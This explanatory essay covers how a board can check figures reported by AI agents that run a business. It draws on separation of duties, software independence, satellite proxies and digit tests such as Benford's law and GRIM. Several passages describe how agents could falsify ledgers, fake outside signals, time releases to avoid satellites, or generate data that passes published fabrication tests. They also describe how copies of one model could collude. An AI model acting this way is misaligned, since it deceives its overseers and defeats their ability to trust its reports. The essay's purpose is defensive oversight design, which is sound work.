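In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson turned these commercial rules into a model for computer systems. They argued that most businesses care more about keeping data correct than keeping it secret. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that a stock list or ledger has a physical counterpart, so someone can check it by counting the goods or the money.

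In the Clark-Wilson model, users can change important data only through approved programs, each of which leaves the records consistent. For example, a program that books a transfer of pallets would enter the departure and the arrival together. To separate duties, the system keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. The buying agent could run the program that creates orders but not the one that records deliveries. Whoever approves a program may not run it. Every change goes into a log that users can add to but not rewrite. Another procedure checks that the data agree with each other and with the outside world.

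Companies can separate duties in other ways. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. The product separated duties and had an integrity policy they considered sensible, but it broke Clark and Wilson's rules. They also discuss dynamic separation of duty, in which the same person may prepare one payment and approve another, but may not prepare and approve the same one. This suits AI agents, which can switch jobs in seconds, but it works only if the system correctly identifies who is acting. An agent that can create user accounts could prepare a payment under one name and approve it under another.

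The model also depends on the approved programs being correct. If agents write these programs and other agents approve them, a faulty valuation formula could pass through every step with the right permissions.

A voting system can be designed so that its results can be checked even if nobody can fully check its software. Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, call a system software-independent if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. A touch-screen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test because, if it records the wrong candidate, there is no other record of the voter's choice. A scanner that reads paper ballots passes, even if its software is full of faults, because officials can count the ballots by hand.

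Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests testing a system by imagining that an adversary can secretly replace any of its software. If the adversary could then change the result without risking detection, the system is software-dependent. The adversary also represents programming mistakes, which can do the same damage.

The board can run this thought experiment on each figure in its report by imagining that every agent in the company is working against it. The $5 million passes if the board can ask the bank, and today's stock passes if an inspector can reach the racks. Last March's stock may fail, because the pallets are no longer there to count. Rivest gives a similar example of an electronic register that records which voters turned up. Without a paper record from the day, nobody can later verify the number of voters, even if the ballots are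 on paper. To make old stock figures checkable, the board needs someone outside the company, such as the warehouse company, to record the stock at the time.

Rivest also distinguishes between detecting an error and correcting it. He calls a system strongly software-independent if officials can correct a wrong result without holding the election again. A hash that no longer matches a log shows that someone has changed the log, but not what it originally contained. If the board keeps its own copy of the log, it can detect the change and see the original contents.

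A system can be software-independent even if nobody audits it, since the definition requires only that people could detect a fault. Rivest himself thinks officials should always audit. Madoff's trading was checkable in this sense once he gave the SEC his account number.

### Reports that bypass the agents

The board can check more of the company's figures if it arranges to receive information that doesn't pass through the agents. The simplest source is the bank, which can send records of balances and payments straight to the board. The warehouse company can do the same with its receipts. A log of the agents' actions is also useful if the agents can't write to it or decide what goes into it.

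Customers can help find what the agents have left out of a report. Some voting systems give each voter a receipt that doesn't reveal her vote but lets her check that the system recorded it. The distributor's board could similarly give a numbered receipt to each customer who claims a refund, and run a website that lists every receipt number in the agents' report. If the agents leave out 100 claims and 3% of customers check their numbers, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. This assumes that customers check independently, that the agents can't predict who will check, and that the receipts don't come from the agents.

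Employees see things that no data feed contains, but they may stay silent if the agents control their jobs. Andon Market has partly solved this problem. Its attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), so they can notice when goods on the stock list kept by Luna, the AI that runs the shop, are missing. The attendants work for Andon Labs, not Luna, so they can report a false figure to their employer, and Luna can't stop their wages.

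The protection is incomplete because Luna interviews applicants, sets the rota and can recommend dismissal. When the lab reviews such a recommendation, it should also check whether the worker had recently complained about Luna. The shop's other duties are less separate, because Luna both spends the money and keeps the books. The lab therefore has to reconcile the accounts itself.

A reporting channel is also useless if the person who receives the reports ignores them. Harry Markopolos repeatedly sent the SEC detailed warnings about Madoff. According to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*, a branch chief took an "instant dislike" to him and declined to take his thick file of evidence. The distributor's board should name a person who must answer each report from staff, and have someone else check that each one is answered.

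### Preventing tampering or detecting it

Passwords and access limits make records harder to falsify, penalties discourage people from trying, and bank data and stock counts help detect false records. A company has good reason to use both prevention and detection, because if a safeguard fails, the false record may look just like a true one. However, economists have found a situation in which stricter safeguards can leave the principal with less information.

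Alonso and Câmara (2021), in *Organizing Data Analytics*, study a principal who decides whether to approve a project. One employee designs a test of the project, and another runs the test and reports the result. Both employees always want the project approved. The principal sees how the test works and may audit the report to learn the true result.

Suppose the distributor's agents want to open a fifth warehouse. The board thinks there is a 30% chance that it would pay off, and will approve it if the chance is at least 50%. If the board audits every report perfectly, the agents can't lie about a test's result, but they can choose an easy test, one that every good warehouse passes and three in seven bad ones also pass. The proposed warehouse then has a 60% chance of passing (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7). A pass raises the chance that it would pay off to 50%, which is just enough for the board to approve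 it. On average, the board does no better than if it had kept four warehouses.

Now suppose the board audits only some reports, and the agents know this. An unaudited pass may now be false, so the board trusts it less. A pass on the easy test no longer persuades the board, and the agents need a harder test. If only good projects can pass the new test, and the agents falsely report a pass in three out of seven failures, an unaudited pass again means a 50% chance of success. But when an audit confirms a pass, the board knows that the project is good, so it gains from those audits, whereas it gained nothing from perfect audits of the easy test.

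Alonso and Câmara also find that the principal should usually have different employees design the test and report the result. Falsifying a result is burdensome, so an employee who does both jobs will tend to choose an easier test to reduce how often he has to falsify.

These results come from a mathematical model, not from observing companies. They require the principal to know what the agents want and to be able to commit in advance to imperfect audits. If she is also considering whether to shrink the business, perfect audits and a single employee for both tasks can be better. The most important assumption is that she can't design the test herself. The distributor's board can decide that someone should count the pallets, so it has no reason to make stock counts unreliable. For a proposal like the fifth warehouse, the board should set the test itself if it knows enough about the business,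 and then audit the result as thoroughly as it can afford.

### What separation costs

Dividing the work makes it slower. Two visitors to Andon Market tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline, The Next Web reports. The mugs were in the shop, but the employee had no authority to take payment. The visitors exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks before the mugs arrived broken. A shop could avoid this delay with a backup payment method, such as a card reader that sends its records directly to the owner.

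It also requires people to do work that the agents could do for almost nothing. If managers spent two minutes approving each of the distributor's 10,000 monthly orders, the approvals would take 333 hours a month, about two full-time jobs. The board could require approval only for orders above a certain amount, but an agent could then split a large order into several small ones. The accountant would notice the split only by adding up the orders for each customer or supplier.

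The SEC's proposed custody rule met strong opposition over its cost. The SEC received more than 1,300 letters about the rule, about 1,100 of them form letters or near copies from smaller advisory firms. Many advisers said that surprise examinations could put small firms out of business. The SEC exempted advisers whose only access to client money was the right to deduct their fees, partly because clients could check those fees on the custodian's statements. The distributor could save money similarly by using direct bank data for routine payments and paying people to examine the stock.

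### Separate roles, same model

The main objection to dividing duties among AI agents is that the agents may all be copies of one model. If three people would each independently go along with a fraud 10% of the time, all three would do so in only one case out of 1,000. If three copies of a model have the same 10% rate but always respond alike, all three would do so in one case out of ten. Real copies probably fall between these extremes, since they have different instructions and see different information, but the board can't assume that agents with different jobs make independent decisions.

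Even so, some of the separation would remain. A buying agent without access to the ledger can't write to it, whatever model the agent runs on. But this protection disappears if a lead agent can give orders to both the buyer and the bookkeeper, or take over their accounts. At an Andon Labs café, according to Fortune (2026), the lead agent advertised a job, screened and interviewed the applicants, and made the offers itself. Giving those steps to four sub-agents would add little independence if the lead agent still told each of them what to do.

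The SEC faced a similar question about custodians that belong to the same group as the investment adviser. Such a custodian counts as "operationally independent" only if the adviser's staff have no access to the assets it holds, don't work for it and don't share its premises. The two firms' staff with access to client assets also can't have a common supervisor. Copies of a model under one lead agent would fail this supervision test. Even when a related custodian meets these conditions, the SEC thinks it may be riskier than an unrelated one.

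Using models from several companies might help, but at the distributor, agents from two suppliers could both read the same false delivery note and agree that the pallet had arrived. Rivest rejected a similar proposal for elections, which was to run voting systems from different suppliers side by side and compare their records. He thought this would be difficult to arrange and probably wouldn't remove the dependence on software.

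If the board can keep only some duties away from the agents, it should start with holding the assets and reconciling the records. The agents can then propose orders and keep the books, because an accountant who checks the books against information from the bank and the warehouse company can find false entries without knowing which model wrote them.

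## What can satellites and other outside data show about a reported figure?

The distributor's accountant can compare the books with lists from the bank and the warehouse company, because both record the same things the agents report. Many figures have no second record. For example, nobody outside a government independently adds up everything its country produces. A checker can still look for what economists call a proxy, which is something that rises and falls with the reported figure but isn't produced by the reporter.

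A verifier first estimates how the reported figure normally moves with a proxy from outside data, using many reporters or many past periods. She then predicts each figure from the proxy and looks for reports that differ from the prediction by more than the usual error. Economists have widely applied this method to national income, using nighttime satellite images.

### Night lights and national income

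People use more light in the evening as their incomes rise, and satellites can record that light. The longest series comes from US Air Force weather satellites, whose sensors were meant to detect moonlit clouds. The satellites pass over every place between 8:30 and 10 pm local time and score the brightness of each patch of about one square kilometre from 0 to 63. Government scientists exclude readings affected by clouds, moonlight, forest fires or the northern lights, then average the rest for each year.

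Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, compared these scores with the gross domestic product (GDP) of 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. GDP is the value of the goods and services a country produces. Their basic equation is:

log GDP = ψ × log light + country effect + year effect + error

The country effect absorbs lasting differences, such as a habit of lighting streets brightly. The year effect absorbs changes that affect every country, such as a new satellite with a more sensitive camera. The equation therefore tests whether a country's GDP is unusually high in the years when its lights are unusually bright. The estimate of ψ is 0.277, which means 10% more light goes with about 2.7% more GDP.

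This doesn't mean that light grows almost four times as fast as income. Henderson and colleagues estimate that 1% of true income growth adds slightly more than 1% to light. They call this second number β, and explain how the two fit together:

ψ = (1 ÷ β) × (share of the variation in light growth that comes from income growth)

If ψ is about 0.3 and β is about 1, the share is also about 0.3, so roughly 70% of the variation in light growth has other causes. One is the mix of industries, since producing more steel adds more visible light than producing more software. The researchers left out Equatorial Guinea because nearly all its light came from gas flares.

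Light is too noisy to be a good guide to one country's GDP in one year. After Henderson and colleagues remove the country and year averages, light explains about 21% of the remaining variation in GDP. Knowing the light therefore reduces the typical error of a guess about GDP by only 11%, because √(1 − 0.21) is 0.89. The average relation is much more certain because it is estimated from 3,015 observations, and the 95% confidence interval for ψ is about 0.22 to 0.34.

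A noisy proxy can improve a bad official figure. For countries with very weak statistics, Henderson and colleagues give roughly equal weight to official growth and growth predicted from satellite measurements of light. If a government reports 6% and the prediction from light is 2%, the best estimate is about 4%. This works only if the errors in the two sources are unrelated, which is plausible because clouds and ageing sensors distort the light data but don't affect a statistics office's figures.

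A reported figure can differ from an outside estimate without anyone having lied. Henderson and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund study of Jamaica in the 1990s, which used electricity consumption to estimate economic growth. Official growth averaged 0.3% a year, which the study concluded was 2.7 percentage points too low, because informal businesses had grown without appearing in the official figures.

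### Do autocracies exaggerate their growth?

Random mistakes in official GDP don't change ψ on average, because the overstatements and understatements cancel out. A government that routinely inflates its growth by a third does change it, since the same increase in light then goes with a larger increase in reported GDP. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used this difference to look for exaggeration. In simplified form, he estimated:

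growth in reported GDP = (b + c × autocracy) × growth in light + other terms

If autocracies and democracies report in the same way and light tracks their economies equally well, c is zero. Martinez used data on 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and measured autocracy with political freedom ratings from Freedom House, an American organization. He found that the same growth in light went with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, autocracies would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%, which over 20 years would make reported GDP about 15% too high.

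Autocracies also differ from democracies in other ways that could affect the relation. They may be poorer or have more heavy industry. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, Martinez tested a large number of such characteristics and none accounted for the result. He also found that the difference was larger where governments had a stronger incentive to exaggerate or faced weaker constraints, which is harder to explain by the type of industry.

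The formula for ψ allows another innocent explanation. Suppose income growth accounts for 28% of the variation in light growth in democracies and 38% in autocracies, perhaps because autocracies' economies have bigger booms and slumps. If β is 1 everywhere, ψ would then be about 35% higher in autocracies even if every government told the truth. Martinez's findings on incentives are some evidence against this, because there is no obvious reason for noise in the images to change when a government has more to gain from exaggerating.

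Later work has raised doubts about whether there is a single normal relation between light and GDP. In *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) studied counties in China and the United States and districts in Indonesia, and found that the relation varied with the size of the area, whether it was part of a big city, and the period. These local results don't directly test Martinez's comparison of countries, but they make it riskier to assume that a difference in the relation comes from false reporting.

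The images have faults too. Gibson, Olivia and Boe-Gibson warn in a review of night-light data that the satellites weren't designed for economists and can give misleading comparisons over time and for small or rural areas. Martinez's data come from the older weather satellites. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) later published a series for 1992 to 2023 that corrects for city centres too bright for the sensors, light that spills into neighbouring areas, and the change to newer satellites. In several low-income settings, the corrected series predicted local development better than the original data.

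Martinez's estimate also depends on how honestly the democracies report growth. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) used night lights to study democracies and found that they over-report growth too. An overstatement of around 1% was associated with a rise of about 0.5% in the share of voters who intended to support the government. If democracies exaggerate, comparing autocracies with them makes the autocracies look more honest than they are.

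### Finding a pattern is easier than catching one liar

The 35% is an average, so it could mean that every autocracy exaggerates by 35%, or that half exaggerate by 70% and the rest report accurately. The method is more reliable for detecting a pattern across many reporters than a lie by any single one.

China is an example of how hard it is to judge a single country's figures. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night lights in China's provinces to decide how much weight to give other indicators, such as bank loans and rail freight. Their estimate of growth in late 2015 was slightly above the official rate, at a time when many analysts suspected a collapse. They found no exaggeration in China's figures, although the average autocracy seems to exaggerate a good deal.

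Other outside estimates of China's growth disagree with one another. The official figure for 2025 was 5.0%, which matched the government's target. The Bank of Finland's estimate was about one percentage point lower, according to Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026). Alchempro's *China's real GDP estimated to grow 2.5-3% in 2025* (2025) reports a much lower estimate from Rhodium Group, an American research firm. However, in *Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues found no recent overstatement in data up to the end of 2024. They used indicators such as industrial production, retail sales and other countries' exports to China, and acknowledge that no statistical model can settle the question.

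Some of these methods would also miss a lie that stayed the same size every year. Clark and colleagues converted their index into growth rates by fitting it to official GDP up to 2012, and Barcelona and colleagues assume that official GDP is informative about the long-run trend. If the government had added one percentage point to growth every year, both methods would have treated the extra point as normal. They are better at detecting a change that the reporter has smoothed over. Barcelona and colleagues' indicators suggest that growth fell by five percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while the official rate hardly moved.

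False alarms are another problem when a checker screens many reporters. If 200 honest reporters each send one figure, and she investigates every figure more than two standard errors above its prediction, she will flag four or five of them by chance. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) screens cities by comparing their rank in reported GDP with their rank in night light. A city that is 25th in GDP but 40th in light gets a score of 15, which the study treats as a sign of potential over-reporting. A city full of software companies could get the same score while reporting its GDP honestly, so the score is a good reason to examine a city's accounts but not a substitute for doing so.

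### Oil tanks and methane

Satellite measurements of light are only loosely related to income because many other things affect light. When physics or geometry determines how a measurement relates to a reported figure, outside data can contradict a single report.

Many large oil tanks have a roof that floats on the oil to limit evaporation. As the company removes oil, the roof sinks and the tank's wall casts a longer shadow on it. The wall also casts a shadow on the ground outside, and its length depends on the full height of the tank. Both shadows come from the same sun, so an analyst with one satellite image can calculate:

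share of the tank that is full = 1 − (length of inner shadow ÷ length of outer shadow)

If the outer shadow is 20 metres long and the inner one is 5 metres, the tank is 75% full. A tank 60 metres wide and 15 metres high has a capacity of about 267,000 barrels, so at 75% full it contains about 200,000. A report of 300,000 barrels for that tank is impossible because it exceeds the capacity. An error of one metre in measuring the inner shadow would change the estimate by about 13,000 barrels. Analysts can add up the estimates for many such tanks to estimate the stocks of a port or a country.

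The shadows show how high the roof floats, but not what liquid is under it. A tank of water under a thin layer of oil, like those at Allied, would look the same as a tank full of oil. The method also doesn't work on tanks with fixed roofs or on underground storage, and ordinary cameras can't see through cloud.

Methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas, absorbs particular wavelengths of infrared light. An instrument on an aircraft or satellite can measure how much of that light is missing from the sunlight reflected by the ground, and an analyst can then work out how much extra methane is in the air. To turn this amount into a rate of emission, she also needs the wind speed:

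emission rate = extra methane in the plume × wind speed ÷ length of the plume

For example, if a plume one kilometre long contains 100 kilograms of extra methane and the wind is blowing at three metres a second, the site is releasing 0.3 kilograms a second, or about a tonne an hour. If the wind is actually 30% faster, the release rate is also 30% higher.

Operators have often calculated their emissions instead of measuring them, by multiplying the number of valves, pumps and other parts by a standard leakage rate for each. This method can miss a valve stuck open or a flare that has gone out, so measured emissions can be far above the reported figure even when the operator applied its formula honestly. The principal first needs to know that the figure is wrong, and the measurement still shows that.

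But one measurement can't establish a yearly total. If a site releases a large plume 5% of the time, a satellite has a 5% chance of detecting it on a single pass and a 64% chance of detecting it at least once in 20 independent passes. An analyst whose only measurement catches the plume could overestimate the total by assuming that the release continues all year. Small leaks may also be too faint for the instrument to detect. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so an operator could in principle schedule releases for times when none is overhead.

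### When outside data aren't really outside

The Becker Friedman Institute describes night lights as largely immune to manipulation. That is reasonable for a country, because lighting up whole provinces to support a false growth rate would cost a great deal. A single company could fake signs of activity much more cheaply. An agent that knows the board monitors a warehouse's electricity use can leave the lights and heating on all night, and one that expects a satellite to count lorries can rent some and park them in the yard. An outside measure is harder to manipulate if the reporter doesn't know which one the checker uses, or if faking it would cost about as much as doing the work.

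Some data that appear to come from outside are supplied by the party being checked. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, and commercial services collect and map the signals. But each position comes from equipment on the ship, and a crew can switch the transmitter off or send false coordinates. A map showing that a cargo has reached port may therefore repeat the shipper's own claim. A satellite radar image can show whether a ship of the right size was at that position, but not what was in the hold.

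Image-generating software can produce a convincing satellite picture of a full car park or a finished building. The board should therefore get its images from the satellite's operator or a public archive, not from the agents. It can also compare images from two operators taken on the same day, since an agent would have to tamper with both in the same way. An authentic image can still mislead if the agents chose the date.

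A vendor that estimates companies' sales may buy card payment data from banks, but it may also buy order records from the companies themselves. If the distributor's agents sell the vendor their order file, the vendor's estimate will agree with their report even if both are false. Before relying on such an estimate, the board should ask the vendor where every input comes from and whether the distributor supplies, pays for or can correct any of them.

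### What outside data could show about the distributor

A satellite image alone can refute a specific claim about something large and physical. If the agents report that a fifth warehouse opened in May and an image from June shows an empty field at the site, the report is false. But the distributor's 2,000 pallets are under a roof, so an image can't show whether 200 are missing, and it can't show the $5 million at the bank either. The board still needs an inspector to check the pallets and a reply from the bank about the money.

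The 10,000 monthly orders are somewhere in between, because they leave in lorries. Suppose the board buys counts of lorries in the four yards, and that over the past two years these counts have predicted monthly orders with a standard error of 600. If the agents now report 10,000 orders when the true number is 9,000, the report will typically be 1,000 above the prediction, or 1.7 standard errors. An honest report would be at least that far above the prediction about one month in 20, so the board couldn't conclude much from the gap.

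If the agents overstate orders by 1,000 every month for a year, the evidence becomes much stronger. Provided that the monthly errors are independent, the standard error of the average gap falls to 600 ÷ √12, or about 173, so the average gap is almost six standard errors. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but the drivers may have started loading the lorries more fully, which would produce the same gap. The board could settle this by asking the haulage company how many parcels it carried.

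If the agents had already been adding orders during the two years that the board used to estimate the relation, the lorry counts would show no gap. The board should therefore estimate it from months in which someone has checked the orders with the haulage company or the customers. It also has to re-estimate it when the business changes, for example if the distributor starts selling software licences that customers download.

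## Can invented numbers be recognized from the numbers alone?

Many figures cannot be checked against an outside measurement, and a board may have only the company's own ledger to examine. However, people who make up numbers often leave patterns in them, and statisticians have developed tests that look for these patterns without outside data.

### Benford's law

In many collections of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed this in 1881 because the early pages of books of logarithms were more worn than the later ones. In 1938 the physicist Frank Benford confirmed it on more than 20 sets of data, as Shao, Lu and Yang recount in *Benford's Curse* (2025). Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

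P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

In *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) explain the law with a $100 investment that doubles every year. Its value begins with a 1 for the 12 months it takes to reach $200. It then begins with a 2 for seven months, because it needs to grow by only half to reach $300, and later with a 9 for less than two months. The value takes about 40 months to grow tenfold, and it begins with a 1 for 12 of them, or 30% of the time.

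Numbers behave the same way when they are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, for example when about as many payments lie between $100 and $1,000 as between $1,000 and $10,000. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the distance from 1 to 2 is 30% of the distance from 1 to 10.

The distributor's payments to suppliers might follow Benford's law, since they range from $15 for a roll of tape to $300,000 for a container. Its stock list wouldn't follow the law if nearly every pallet is worth between $5,000 and $20,000, because hardly any value would begin with a 2, 3 or 4. The list would then fail the test even if every pallet existed. For customs declarations, Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Robust inference under Benford's law* relying on the law only when a trader deals in many kinds of goods, at least one for every five transactions.

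To test a ledger, an inspector counts the first digits and compares them with the law. Suppose the bookkeeping agent invents 50 payments of just under $10,000, because a manager has to approve anything larger. The other 950 payments are real and follow the law exactly:

| First digit | Expected in 1,000 payments | Found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 | 286 |
| 2 | 176 | 167 |
| 3 | 125 | 119 |
| 4 | 97 | 92 |
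| 5 | 79 | 75 |
| 6 | 67 | 64 |
| 7 | 58 | 55 |
| 8 | 51 | 49 |
| 9 | 46 | 93 |

The usual score, chi-square, is the sum of (found − expected)² ÷ expected over all the digits. An honest ledger that follows Benford's law scores above 20 only about 1 time in 100. The ledger here scores about 50, almost entirely because of the nines, so the inspector knows which payments to look at first.

The score also depends on the size of the ledger. If a harmless habit, such as a regular order for $950, adds 3 to the score of 1,000 payments, it adds 30 to the score of 10,000. A trivial deviation can therefore produce an alarming score in a large ledger, so she should also look at how big the deviation is.

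### Greek deficits and Ukrainian votes

Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues (2011), in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data*, applied a Benford test to the figures that EU governments report to show they are keeping to deficit limits. The data covered 27 countries over a decade, according to Elliott (2015), in *Could Data Science Have Saved Greece*. Among the euro countries, Greece deviated most from Benford's law. Its figures had indeed been wrong. In late 2009 a new prime minister announced that the deficit was about 12.5% of GDP, not 3.7% (Harford, *Look out for No. 1*, 2011).

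But the study came out after that announcement, and the public had known since 2004 that Greece joined the euro on incorrect figures. The test's result therefore matched what people already suspected, which is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. A ranking also puts some country first even if all of them report honestly. And the test can miss a huge fraud. Crossing Wall Street's *Benford's Law and Greece* quotes Harford's remark that Bernard Madoff's monthly returns were compatible with Benford's law.

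Deckert and colleagues found that Benford's law was about as successful as a coin toss at identifying election fraud. They tested it on simulated elections, some fair and some in which they had moved votes from one candidate to the other, and on real results from Ukraine and Russia, for which they had other evidence of where fraud was likely.

Honest vote counts can depart from Benford's law partly because voting districts are often similar in size. In a close race between two candidates in districts of 100 to 1,000 voters, the most common first digits are 4, 5 and 6. Researchers had therefore turned to second digits, but Deckert and colleagues argue that no theory explains why those should follow the law in honest counts either. If many local officials cheat in different ways, their combined effect might even bring the totals closer to the law.

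The political scientist Walter Mebane, who had developed the second-digit test, objected in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* that the simulations didn't resemble any actual election. Even so, he called the usefulness of such tests an open question.

Deckert and colleagues see more promise in tests based on how people cheat. Officials who make up vote totals may round them to end in 0 or 5, or avoid endings such as 33 because they don't look random, though the last two digits of honest totals should match about a tenth of the time. An AI agent using a random number generator need not produce either pattern.

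### Averages that can't exist

Some reported numbers are impossible whatever the data were. Suppose 20 customers rate the distributor's service in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the agent reports a mean of 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings has a mean of 3.48.

Brown and Heathers named this check GRIM, for granularity-related inconsistency of means. In *The GRIM Test* (2017), they tried it on 260 psychology articles. It could be used on only 71, but 36 of these appeared to contain at least one impossible mean.

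An impossible mean shows that something is wrong, but not what. If 21 customers replied and their ratings added up to 73, the mean would round to 3.48, so the agent may have reported the wrong number of replies. GRIM also can't test an average over 10,000 orders, because with 100 or more ratings, every mean with two decimal places is possible.

An agent can pass a check like GRIM by inventing 20 ratings and then calculating their mean. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), a study of fabricated tables in scientific papers, says such checks weren't designed for papers that a language model has made up entirely.

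### Two fonts in one spreadsheet

A file of raw data contains more clues to fabrication than an average does. In 2012 five researchers published an experiment with 13,488 policies at an American car insurer. Customers reported their cars' mileage and signed a promise of honesty at either the top or the bottom of the form. Those who signed at the top appeared to have driven 10% more, which suggested that signing first made people more honest.

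The data became public in 2020. A year later, anonymous researchers and the three academics who write Data Colada, a blog that examines published research, showed that someone had fabricated the data.

Most people drive a moderate amount, and a few drive very little or a great deal. In this file, however, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. For the first car on each policy, 1,339 customers had driven between 45,000 and 50,000 miles, and none had driven further. A spreadsheet's random number function produces this pattern when its range is set to 0 to 50,000.

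People also tend to round numbers. Many of the readings the insurer already had on file ended in 00 or 000, but these endings were no more common than any others in the readings from the experiment.

The oddest clue was the typeface. Half of the earlier readings for the first car were in Calibri and the other half, exactly 6,744, were in Cambria. Customers listed in one font tended to have a near match in the other, with readings up to 1,000 miles higher. Apparently someone had copied the rows and added a small random number to each reading to hide it. Data Colada ran a million simulations, and in none of them were the two halves this similar by chance.

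The file couldn't show who had fabricated the data. One of the paper's authors accepted the findings and, with two co-authors, asked the journal to retract the paper, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog.

Nobody could have found these clues in the published averages, so a board should ask for the files behind a report. But the clues all came from carelessness. A forger who drew the distances from a more natural distribution, rounded some of them and used one font would have left far fewer clues.

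Just asking for the data used to be a useful test. *Can I trust this paper?* describes a journal editor who requested the data behind 41 papers with suspiciously beautiful results. The authors withdrew 21 of the papers at once, and the editor rejected another 19 because the data were insufficient or didn't match the results. Presumably, inventing the data would have been too much work for many of these authors. An AI agent could invent tables of data in minutes, and perhaps images too. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* cites a survey in which 250 scientists tried to tell real microscope images from AI-generated ones and did no better than chance.

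### Most alarms can be false

When few ledgers are false, most of the ledgers that even a fairly good test flags will be honest. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 ledgers, 20 of which contain invented numbers. If the test catches 70% of the false ledgers and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, it will flag 14 false ledgers and 49 honest ones.

- It flags 14 of the 20 false ledgers.
- It also flags 49 of the 980 honest ones.

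Only 14 of the 63 flagged ledgers, or 22%, are false. The other 937 ledgers pass, and 6 of them are false, so passing lowers the chance that a ledger is false from 2% to about 0.6%.

The share of flagged ledgers that are actually false depends heavily on how common fraud is. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined the individual patient data from 153 clinical trials and found false data in 44% of them. If 440 of the 1,000 ledgers were false, the same test would flag 308 of them along with 28 genuine ledgers, so 92% of the flagged ledgers would be false.

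Regulators often don't know the true rate of violations. Barabesi and colleagues point out that customs investigators examine only a small minority of transactions, so some that look clean may be undetected violations.

A second test can remove many false alarms if its errors are independent of the first test's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 10 of the 14 false ledgers and only 2 or 3 of the 49 honest ones. Two tests of the digits in the same ledger aren't independent, because unusual but honest prices could make it fail both. Asking a few suppliers to confirm their invoices would be a better second test.

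### When the reporter knows the test

Digit tests can work very well on forgers who don't know about them. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* used digit frequencies and machine learning to tell real tumour measurements from fakes with nearly perfect accuracy. The fakes were made by three methods, including random number generation.

Barabesi and colleagues simulated a trader who knows that customs officers use Benford's law. The trader makes up values, then replaces the first digit of each so that the first digits follow the law. The usual first-digit test flagged about 1% of batches of 500 such values, the same rate as for honest batches.

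The new tests look at the digits after the first. For a declared value of €3,472, they drop the 3 and examine the remaining 472. If the trader has corrected only the first digits, the rest will usually have the wrong distribution. One combination of the tests caught between 8% and more than 99% of the simulated forgeries, depending on how the trader had made up the values.

Barabesi and colleagues also tested data from real traders whom investigators considered suspicious. One trader had 290 distinct values whose first digits fit Benford's law well. But on one of the new tests, the values showed a mismatch so large that honest data would produce it less than once in 10,000 times. The researchers think this justifies a closer inspection, but they don't call it proof of fraud, because legitimate trade can also produce unusual digits.

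An agent can get around these tests too. If it picks random numbers between 2 and 5 and raises 10 to each of those powers, it gets values from $100 to $100,000 that follow Benford's law in every digit. Barabesi and colleagues expect legal and administrative constraints to make this difficult for a trader, since the values must also make sense in a declaration. But an AI agent could generate thousands of versions of a ledger and submit one that meets the constraints and passes every published test.

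### Data invented by language models

Language models may produce plausible digits by default. Shao and colleagues found that the digits in a large collection of training text closely follow Benford's law. They then gave six open models arithmetic problems whose correct answers contained every digit equally often, and the models produced too many small digits. When one of the models, Mistral-7B, gave a wrong answer, the first incorrect digit tended to follow Benford's law. These were small models doing arithmetic, so the result only hints at what digits a large model would produce in a false ledger.

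In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to invent patient data for clinical trials that never happened, then tested the data for signs of fabrication. The first 12 datasets contained 103 such signs, including weekend visits, wrong ages and names that didn't match the patient's gender, according to Scimex's *Fake medical datasets created by ChatGPT are pretty hard to spot*. After a customized version of ChatGPT refined the datasets, they failed only 14 of 304 statistical tests, and 4 of the 12 passed as authentic.

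The columns in the invented data were often too weakly related to one another. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, found similar faults in newer models. They gave three models the averages and spreads of 12 variables from real hip-fracture patients and asked each to invent 1,000 patients with plausible relationships between the variables. Gemini 3.8 Flash reproduced the averages almost exactly.

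Relationships between variables were less reliable in the invented data. Real patients who stayed longer in hospital tended to receive more rehabilitation, with a correlation of 0.73 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the invented data, the correlation was 0.84 for Gemini, 0.41 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.02 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 24 of Claude's records, the patient received more rehabilitation than a generous daily limit would allow.

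The researchers asked each model only once and didn't ask it to avoid detection, so a determined forger could do better. They also had the real data for comparison. A checker without such data could have caught the 24 records that broke the limit, but wouldn't have known that the correlation should be 0.73.

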